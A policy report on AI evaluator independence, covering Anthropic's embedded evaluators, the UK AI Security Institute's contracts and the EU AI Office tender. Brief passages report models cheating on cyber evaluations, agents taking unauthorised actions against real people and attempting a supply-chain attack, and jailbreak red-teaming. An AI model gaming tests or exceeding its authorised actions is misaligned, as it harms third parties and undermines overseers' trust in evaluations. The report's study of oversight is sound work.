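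Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as a partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and said that Faculty would lead the work. Faculty's tasks include red teaming, tests of safeguards, and alignment assessments, which examine whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

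Most outside testers get a finished or nearly finished model for a short time. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to staff. They can therefore check things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as whether the company kept a promise to delay a release until it had fixed a fault. They may also notice when Anthropic's own testers have missed something.

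Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice, which "informs their safety approach" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). That knowledge would help test whether an AI agent might misuse a company's email system. It is less relevant to testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for which Faculty's work for the institute is probably a better qualification. Accenture also gained its knowledge of business use by selling and installing AI, including Claude, which is the same business that creates its conflict of interest.

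Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said money from a pooled fund or from government would be better, but that neither source existed yet. Proposals to separate the payer from the evaluator are motivated by the worry that evaluators will hesitate to anger the company that pays them. Stanciuc also reported that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic is therefore buying evaluations from a company that also buys its products.

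Anthropic says that it and Accenture each "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. A Reuters story carried by the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), describes the companies as "committing" the money, but an expectation is easier to abandon than a commitment. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, roughly 80 times what the institute is known to have paid Faculty over a year and a half. It is unclear how much of the money would be fees for evaluating Anthropic's models and how much would go on recruitment, training or computing.

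Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the announcement, which suggests investors thought the deal was good for its business. For a company with revenue of $70 billion, $200 million a year is not a large sum. This gives Accenture an advantage over a small testing firm, which might have to close if it lost its only big client. But the people who run the evaluation and the colleagues who sell Claude to businesses may have much to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic, even if Accenture as a whole does not.

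The agreement is not exclusive. Anthropic has since brought in other evaluators, which reduces its reliance on Accenture's judgement. Accenture is free to evaluate other developers, which would spread its income more widely but also give one firm confidential knowledge of several competing developers.

### Calls for independence

On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed embedded evaluation and asked all frontier developers to adopt it, subject to conditions. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

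The condition that matters most for Accenture is that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers they evaluate. The signatories did not define "significant", but on any ordinary reading it covers a joint business group, 30,000 trained staff and the largest deployment of Claude Code, so Accenture does not meet the condition.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, sets a looser test than the letter, whose signatories worried that any large business relationship could threaten independence. Under Anthropic's test, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass the financial part because of its size, although a firm whose programmers rely heavily on Claude Code might have more trouble with the operational part.

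Many of the signatories have an interest in the condition. They include the heads or staff of evaluation organisations such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which could gain work if developers ruled out large consultancies. The letter is therefore partly a statement by suppliers about who should be allowed to compete. This does not make the condition unreasonable, and signatories from universities also supported it.

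Like Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would welcome outside evaluators with employee-like access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The letter also linked to posts on embedded evaluation by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. These statements show that the idea is popular with developers, but the access, money and publication rights an evaluator gets depend on its agreement with each developer.

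### The dispute over publishing findings

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to publish their findings and the evidence. Developers could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, customers' data, security and public safety. The signatories also wanted evaluators to be able to contact the company's board directly, and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

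Anthropic's September announcement was vaguer. Anthropic said that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It also said that such evaluators can "give the public a more informed account of benefits and risks". That statement describes what evaluators might do, but it does not give Accenture a right to publish whatever it finds.

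Anthropic was more specific about METR, the non-profit evaluator that had been a partner of the British Taskforce in 2023. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, and announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The French technology site Clubic reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can remove the facts that support a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself.

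That is roughly what happened in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used that right.

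Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it may be a safety reason as well as a commercial one if faster progress by competitors would increase the danger. It also fits the letter's exception for intellectual property, at least if the redactions expire. But deeper access can leave an evaluator knowing far more than it can tell the public, and readers of the redacted assessment cannot judge for themselves whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, raised questions about transparency and independent oversight when the access began.

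In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But it disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. An embedded evaluator can therefore publicly contradict Anthropic on a matter the company cares about. However, METR has no consulting business that sells Claude, so its example is weak evidence of how Accenture would behave.

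Access and publication rights also do little for an evaluator that lacks the skill to use them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Which interests are conflicts

The table applies the three American kinds of organisational conflict to each interest. British law does not use these categories, but they separate problems that people have often mixed together in the public debate about Faculty.

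| Interest | Impaired objectivity | Unequal access to information | Biased ground rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling OpenAI's models | Yes, for any test of OpenAI's models or their competitors | Possible, if knowledge of the institute's plans helped Faculty win other public work | No sign of it |
| Safety testing for OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, for tests of either developer's models | Possible, if Faculty's staff worked for both sides | Possible, if Faculty's methods shaped later tenders |
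| Defence work | Weak | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Other government contracts | Weak; Faculty might avoid findings that embarrass a good customer | Possible | Possible, where it advised on AI purchases |
| Staff member in DSIT | Depends on the job | Depends on what the person could see | Depends on whether the person influenced purchases |
| Accenture's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, for the embedded evaluation and any government test of their models | Possible | Possible |
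| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Yes, for any government test of Claude | Yes, if Accenture bids for related government work using what it learned for government | Possible, because its practices may become the standard |

Faculty's defence work attracted the headlines, but it is one of the weakest examples of a conflict of interest. The contract with Hadean gave Faculty no evident reason to want a language model to pass or fail the institute's tests, though people may have good moral reasons to object to military drones, or to a safety tester that helps to build them. Faculty's resale of OpenAI's models, which the Guardian mentioned in passing, is a much clearer conflict.

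DSIT has not said which models Faculty tested for the institute, so it is unclear how serious that conflict was. Even if Faculty worked only on models from companies with which it had no business, its loyalty to OpenAI could have led it to mark down OpenAI's competitors. If it worked on methods and never scored a particular model, it had fewer chances to favour anyone. The November 2024 contract required Faculty to map the weaknesses of selected closed systems, and a supplier reluctant to upset a business partner could have searched that partner's system less thoroughly.

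The embedded evaluation raises a problem of confidential knowledge that the three categories only partly cover. In 2024 and 2025, Faculty learned how the institute thinks about attacks on closed AI systems. It now tests safeguards inside Anthropic, whose models the institute also tests. The standard government terms forbid Faculty to pass on the institute's confidential information, and nothing suggests that it has done so. But the same people may be working for both the institute and Anthropic, and a confidentiality clause doesn't remove their knowledge of which attacks the institute considers most dangerous. Anthropic could therefore be better prepared for the institute's tests than for attacks in general.

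Early entrants may also set the standards for embedded evaluation, which Anthropic acknowledged has none for access or reporting. If Accenture spends $1 billion developing its own procedures, regulators may later copy them because they are the only ones in wide use. Accenture would then have an advantage when bidding for government work that required them, even if it had never tried to influence a tender.

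### Whether a conflict changed a result

A conflict of interest arises from a firm's position, however honestly its staff behave. It is a reason to check their work, but it does not prove that they distorted a finding. Showing that a conflict changed a result would require further evidence, such as a draft report that managers softened, testimony from a member of staff, or a second test in which an independent team found a danger that Faculty should have caught.

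No such evidence about Faculty is public. Its critics in the Guardian described a risk, and the published contracts contain no complaint about the quality or honesty of its work. The sale to Accenture and the agreement with Anthropic came after the institute's last known order, so they could have affected the earlier tests only if Faculty had anticipated them.

The lack of evidence of bias would be more reassuring if outsiders had been able to look for it. The institute has not published Faculty's individual findings, so outsiders cannot compare them with later tests of the same models. A biased search for weaknesses would also be unusually hard to detect, because it would omit weaknesses rather than report false ones. The institute's staff are best placed to know whether Faculty's work was biased, since they received it and may have repeated parts of it.

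Outsiders may have a better chance of seeing whether the conflict of interest affects evaluations at Anthropic, where Accenture, METR and SecureBio all work as evaluators. If Accenture and one of the others tested the same model for the same danger and published separately, readers could see whether Accenture, which also sells Claude, was consistently milder. Competent testers often get different results from the same model, so a single difference would prove little, but a repeated difference in Anthropic's favour would be the first real evidence on whether the conflict matters in practice.

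## What the UK AI Security Institute does itself and what it buys from others

DSIT had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and in three years the institute grew to more than 100 technical staff. It continued to buy evaluations, and its largest known contract for them dates from July 2025.

### Staff, hiring and pay

AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team passed 30 by May 2024. It now has over 100 technical staff, according to the latest official figure, in the annual report that DSIT (2026) published in July. The Civil Service's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts the institute's total staff at about 200. The non-technical staff work on policy, operations, delivery and national security.

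The institute wanted to build tests as well as commission them. In January 2024 it was recruiting research scientists to lead projects that would feed into its own evaluations, and it planned to place research engineers in every research team, according to WiredGov, which carries government announcements.

Normal civil service recruitment was too slow for these jobs. AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service hiring, which normally requires fair and open competition, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets it make exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them. DSIT argued that the team had an urgent goal and that the rest of government lacked the skills.

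The commission responded in 2024 by piloting "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition. The approvals set limits on the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on its use of them. The commission then expanded the pilot and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, a range that includes directors but not most researchers.

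DSIT cited a shortage of people with the right skills to justify both these hiring exceptions and giving Faculty contracts without competition. An independent regulator examined the case for the hiring exceptions and monitored their use, but DSIT decided for itself that only Faculty could do the work.

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. For other jobs, it has to follow the civil service's stricter nationality rules. It also has some freedom on pay. In a 2025 advertisement, it placed a research job outside the government's pay framework for digital and data staff because the job required deep expertise in frontier AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute's recruitment as a success but says its salaries are still lower than in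 the private sector.

### The budget

TIME reported that the institute started with £100 million in public funding, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. AISI has since said it receives £66 million per financial year. DSIT has allocated the institute £240 million from its research budget for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. That would be a small cut from £66 million even before inflation.

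On 24 October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*). If this covers the same four years, the annual average rises to £90 million.

Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government would abolish DSIT, the institute's parent department, so the department may not last that long. A reorganisation could change which officials handle the institute's contracts. But the extra money was announced after the plan to close DSIT, which suggests that the institute itself will survive.

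### Movement between the institute and developers

Neither DSIT nor the institute appears to have published how many staff came from developers or left to join them. The known hires from developers are mostly senior. Jade Leung, who was chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

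People with this background know how developers test their models, which helps them question both developers and suppliers. They may also have friends at the companies whose models they now test, and possibly shares in those companies. It is unclear whether the institute's researchers have to sell such shares, as Ian Hogarth did.

There is less information on departures. Leung gave up her full-time roles for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In a more controversial move that year, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science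 committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford was not on the institute's staff, but the same concern would apply to an evaluator who joined a developer.

Such moves are likely because the Civil Service Commission allows hiring exceptions to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, and developers are obvious employers for people whose terms have ended. In November 2026 the commission published a review of the rules on jobs after government for senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. In testing, seniority may be a poor guide to the risk, because a junior researcher who wrote secret test questions could be more useful to a developer than a director who saw only the results.

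### What the institute's staff do themselves

The institute's best-known product is Inspect, software for building and running evaluations. A tester can use it to send prompts to a model, give the model tools, hold a conversation over several turns and have a second model grade the answers. AISI made the code public in April 2024. It has since released software for isolating AI agents during tests and for analysing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect.

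Inspect can also help the institute supervise contractors. If a supplier writes a test in Inspect, the institute's staff can rerun it on another model, change the settings and read the transcripts, without relying on the supplier's summary. Reading the transcripts is important because a score alone can be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

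The institute's staff also test models before release. By January 2025 they had tested 16 models, including at least three before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The total had passed 30 by December, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025).

Much of the work published in 2026 concerns hacking. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber attacks. It assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with CAISI. Its red team published an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks, general ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and used it against the best-defended systems. Beaumont wrote that the institute's biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025.

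In January 2025 the institute lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to examine the weights of frontier models for dangers, TIME reported. By July 2025 its staff were researching "white box" methods of controlling AI, which use information from inside a model. They would still need a developer's permission to use these methods on a closed system.

However large its staff, the institute depends on developers to give it access to their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but it has no legal power to demand a model if this happens again.

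In-house testing can also go badly wrong. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and those still to be done. The same test run by a contractor would have carried the same risk, and AISI would have depended on the contractor to notice and report what the agents did.

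### Studies with outside firms

The institute worked with Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, to study how a model's hacking scores change with its token budget, which is the amount of text it can process during a task. In results published in early 2026, they found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

Processing costs money, so a supplier paid a fixed fee has a reason to stop a test early, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. A buyer unaware of this might accept the result, but the institute's staff know about the problem and could specify a minimum processing budget in a contract.

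The firm's only known contract with the institute could have run no later than June 2025. The study may have used work from that period, or the firm and the institute may have had a later arrangement that does not appear in the procurement records.

The institute also worked with Gray Swan, a security start-up, to red-team AI agents. They found 62,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Beaumont. A team of about 100 people would struggle to find that many by hand.

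The institute presented its 2026 evaluations of GPT-5.5 and of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as its own work. The government also said that "AISI red-teamers" searched for universal jailbreaks in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In these examples, staff test named models and outsiders help with methods or with large numbers of attacks. But the examples cover only a small part of the institute's work, and a contractor may have written some of the tests that its staff ran.

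### The other suppliers

The table lists the main suppliers other than Faculty whose contract prices are known.

| Supplier | Date of contract or notice | Price | How DSIT chose it | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | January 2024 | £255,600 | Direct award | Evaluating AI safeguards |
| Turing Innovations | March 2024 | £160,750 | Direct award | Red teaming with human experts |
| Pattern Labs | September 2024 | £459,875 | Competition | New attacks on AI systems, and defences |
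| Deloitte | 2024 | £400,000 | Competition, four bids | Automated tests of chemistry and biology knowledge |
| Smarter Society | Probably 2024 | £2,300,000 | Unclear | Running a fund to source outside evaluations |
| Deloitte | 2025 | £950,000 | Competition, three bids | Chemistry and biology evaluations |
| Rethink Priorities | July 2025 | £5,000,000 | Competition, 18 bids | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities |
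| SaferAI | October 2025 | £63,543 | Direct award | Reviewing the institute's risk assessment methods |

Trail of Bits's task is known only from the title of DSIT's contract notice, *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024), because DSIT described the work as "AI Research". DSIT published the notice on 15 January 2024, the day before it announced Faculty's second contract, and gave the same reason for awarding both without a competition. Evaluating safeguards is closely related to Faculty's work on jailbreaking, so each firm was a plausible candidate for part of the other's contract.

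**Turing Innovations** is the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. DSIT first announced the contract only on Contracts Finder because its value was below the threshold for the register of larger contracts. A later change raised the value above the threshold, so DSIT published a second notice, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. DSIT did not explain in that notice what the extra money was for.

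The Pattern Labs contract has the clearest supervision arrangements. The firm had to spend the first month agreeing the scope with the institute's safeguards researchers and writing a plan for finding attacks. It then had to deliver code, data and reports continuously, and meet an institute researcher weekly to give updates and receive feedback, PublicTechnology reported. The institute could therefore redirect the work before the end, and a researcher who saw the code each week would be well placed to notice a weak method.

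*AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, a tender listed on Stotles, a commercial database of public contracts, gives examples of the chemistry and biology work. The supplier would help check that automated graders were reliable, support an uplift study and test whether models complied with harmful requests. The timing suggests that this tender led to Deloitte's £950,000 contract, but the listing does not include the winner. Checking the graders is a sensitive task to outsource because a grader that is too lenient or too strict affects the results of every test that uses it.

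The institute hired Smarter Society to administer a fund that would pay for outside evaluations. The aim was "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", according to Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*. The listing has no date, but it uses the name that the institute dropped in February 2025. It is unclear whether the £2.3 million includes the money for evaluators or only the cost of administration. If Smarter Society paid the evaluators, their names and fees might not appear in the government's registers.

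Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, won the largest known contract. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) describes the task only as delivering high-quality research and evaluations to inform decisions about AI security risks. DSIT scored bids 70 per cent on quality, 20 per cent on price and 10 per cent on social value. It estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million but awarded £5 million, without explaining the increase or stating how long the contract would last.

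The institute paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation, to examine the institute's own methods of assessing risk, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025). This is the only contract in the table under which an outsider checks the institute. DSIT chose SaferAI without competition, briefly citing technical reasons.

DSIT has published little about how it supervised the suppliers other than Pattern Labs. The institute may have held weekly meetings with all of them. For the £5 million contract, outsiders can't tell how many institute staff oversaw the work, who owned the resulting tests or what would happen if the tests were poor.

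### Spending compared with the budget

The known awards, including Faculty's three priced contracts, add up to £11.4 million.

| Year | Suppliers | Total value awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Faculty | £487,325 |
| 2024 | Faculty (two contracts), Trail of Bits, Turing Innovations, Pattern Labs, Deloitte, Smarter Society | £4,929,330 |
| 2025 | Deloitte, Rethink Priorities, SaferAI | £6,013,543 |
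| All years | | £11,430,198 |

At £66 million a year, the institute would have received £198 million over the three years from September 2023. The known contracts would be about 6 per cent of that. This estimate is rough because the institute's funding probably varied from year to year, and the contract values are what DSIT agreed to pay, which may differ from what it paid.

The true total is higher because this figure excludes Faculty's December 2024 order, whose price DSIT blacked out, and the biology work by FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific. If Faculty's unidentified £2.34 million contract was for the institute, the share would rise to about 7 per cent. If Smarter Society's £2.3 million did not include payments to evaluators, those payments would also add to the total.

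Grants differ from contracts because researchers who receive them usually pursue their own proposals, whereas a contractor does a task that the institute has set. AISI says it can provide more than £15 million in grants, and its Alignment Project has raised £27 million with partners' help for 60 research projects. Adding grants to contracts would show how much the institute depends on outside researchers overall, but it would exaggerate how much evaluation it buys.

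The £66 million also works out at about £330,000 for each of the institute's 200 staff, probably far more than the average salary. A large part of the budget must therefore go on other things, such as grants, computing and contracts, but the published figures do not show how much goes on each.

### Whether buying fell as the staff grew

The institute's buying did not clearly fall as its staff grew. The total value of known awards rose from 2024 to 2025, but only because of one contract with Rethink Priorities. Without it, the 2025 total would be about £1 million, roughly a fifth of the 2024 figure. That contract may also cover several years, in which case annual spending could have fallen. The last known evaluation contract dates from October 2025, although DSIT sometimes publishes notices late.

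There is stronger evidence that the institute changed how it bought. It began to shift towards competition in mid-2024 and continued to do so in 2025, when 18 organisations bid for the contract that Rethink Priorities won. By then the institute had enough technical staff to compare rival methods, and more firms may have entered the market.

The institute also came to rely less on suppliers to attack safeguards. It bought such work from Faculty and Pattern Labs in 2024, and by 2026 its own red team was publishing new ways to defeat the strongest defences. Its staff also worked on safeguards in 2024, so the suppliers added to an existing team, which may have learned from them.

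Cyber security is one of the institute's strongest subjects, but it is also part of the institute's biggest known purchase, so staff have not simply replaced contractors there. The institute may have needed more tests than its staff could write, because models were improving quickly and older tests were becoming too easy. Its experts would have been able to judge what Rethink Priorities delivered. That is harder to assume for the contracts DSIT signed in 2023, when it had few researchers.

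## The EU AI Office's tender for outside evaluators

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff but no legal power to demand access to a model. The European Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. But the unit that evaluates them had only 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission had already hired outside organisations to develop tests and run some of them, through a tender worth about €9 million.

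### The Commission's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, which could cause serious harm across the EU. The main powers are in five articles:

- Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether developers obey the Act and follow approved codes of practice.
- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
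- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access for this purpose, including to source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds.

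Under Article 92, the Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

These experts may do the testing, but the Act gives the Commission the power to demand access, order measures and impose fines. EU case law also limits what the Commission can delegate. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority could give outside bodies clearly defined executive tasks, but not wide discretion. A contractor could therefore report that a model helps beginners grow a dangerous virus, but the Commission would have to decide whether to take the model off the market.

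The AI Office began by asking developers for documents, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests come before testing because, under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model for compliance only if the information it has already requested is insufficient.

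Few other governments have comparable powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. Of these, only the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

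### What the Commission asked for

The Commission gave advance notice of the tender, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, in spring 2025. It published the call for bids on 10 July with a deadline of 25 August, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an entry in a Romanian tender database. That gave bidders just over six weeks. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to wired-gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*.

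The tender has six lots, which organisations could bid for separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists each lot's budget from the spring notice. The July call gave a slightly higher total of €9.33 million, so the budgets for some lots may have increased.

| Lot | Subject | Budget in spring 2025 | Lead contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million | FAR.AI |
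| 2 | Cyber attacks | €2.00 million | Unknown |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.80 million | Unknown |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.20 million | Unknown; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.20 million | Technopolis Group |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unknown |

The first five lots involve similar work, according to the European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Each contractor organises workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm, describe specific scenarios and set thresholds. In the biology workshops, for example, participants might conclude that beginners usually fail at one laboratory step. They would then set a threshold for how much help with that step is too much.

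Contractors then build new tests that are "private to the Commission", so that developers cannot train models on them, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a report template so that the AI Office can compare results. They carry out complex work, such as red teaming and uplift studies, when the AI Office asks, and give regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation methods.

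Setting thresholds is the task closest to the decisions that the Commission must make itself. A biologist can estimate how much a model's advice raises a beginner's chance of success, but deciding how much extra danger the EU should accept is a political judgement. If the AI Office's staff simply adopt a contractor's number, the contractor will have made much of the decision that the Commission signs.

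The AI Office also needs its own thresholds so that it does not rely on those of developers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe, and that nobody makes them disclose choices such as when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification of these choices. The AI Office could ask its contractors to explain their choices in the same way.

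Lot 6 covers software, cloud support and methods for testing agents. The EU's contractor could build on Inspect, the UK institute's public testing software. Buying software seems less risky than buying judgements about danger, but the AI Office will need staff who can run and change the software without the contractor's help.

The €9.08 million budget is small for so much work. It comes to about €3 million a year over three years, whereas the UK institute receives £66 million a year for all its activities. Six organisations share the biological, chemical and nuclear lot, which is worth €600,000 a year. An uplift study with many participants could use up much of that.

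### The winners

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, announced on 2 February 2026 that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) also names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on weapons threats and Equistamp for building evaluations. The work will last three years and include assessments of frontier models.

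The Commission has bought several parts of the evaluation process from SecureBio. SecureBio will supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that those tests miss (SecureBio, 2026). It will also check the quality of tests and measure how well human experts do on them, so that the AI Office can compare a model's score with theirs. The expert scores need checking as carefully as the questions, because a model looks more dangerous when the experts it is compared with are weak.

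Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) does not give a lot number, but the subject matches lot 5. Technopolis is working with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. It includes a "technical compliance toolkit" for the AI Office. Technopolis had already helped the office prepare the EU's code of practice for AI models.

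SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually went to the same consultants, regardless of how much they knew about AI. The known results are mixed. Specialist non-profits won lot 1, while a general consultancy won the sociotechnical work with help from researchers.

The lead contractors for the other four lots are harder to identify. FAR.AI will do red teaming for lot 4, but it did not name the organisation that hired it. The four lots had a combined budget of €6.08 million, two thirds of the total, and cover risks including cyber attacks and loss of control. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether those contractors also work for developers. The AI Office could solve this by listing every contractor and subcontractor on its website.

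### Contractors with other clients

SecureBio works for two governments and a developer. It had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, the US federal testing body, when the Commission chose it. It is also one of Anthropic's outside evaluators.

The two government contracts do not create an obvious conflict of interest, since both buyers want to know whether a model is dangerous. The contracts could also save money, because SecureBio can use its experience from one in the other. But both governments could make the same mistake. If SecureBio's tests missed a route to a biological weapon, CAISI and the AI Office might each find a model safe and treat the other's result as confirmation. They would be more likely to catch the error if each also used a test from a different supplier.

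SecureBio's work for Anthropic poses a more difficult problem, because SecureBio will help write tests for the Commission that developers are not supposed to see while evaluating the models of a developer that may have to take them. Faculty's move from the UK institute to Anthropic raised the same problem. Nothing suggests that either organisation has passed on any questions. Using different people for the two jobs would reduce this risk, but biosecurity specialists are scarce.

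SaferAI also has two public clients. The DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial notice for SaferAI's review of the UK institute's risk assessment methods dates from October 2025, a few weeks after the EU's deadline for bids. SaferAI was therefore reviewing the UK's methods shortly before it began designing the EU's. This could help the AI Office avoid any mistakes the UK institute made, provided that SaferAI is allowed to share what it learned.

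### Rules on conflicts and confidentiality

Article 92 requires the experts who evaluate models for the Commission to be independent of every provider, which would seem to rule out SecureBio for some of the work. However, the Commission calls the contractors' job "technical assistance" to the AI Office, and the rule may not apply to a firm that only writes tests, because that firm is probably not evaluating a model on the Commission's behalf. Red teaming a particular model for an enforcement case is much closer to what Article 92 describes.

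The EU's Financial Regulation provides a more general check in procurement by requiring the Commission to verify that a winning bidder has no professional conflicting interest that could harm its performance of the contract. Such an interest can arise from the bidder's past or present work for others. This is stricter than the British rule that governed Faculty's contracts, which allowed but did not require a department to consider such conflicts.

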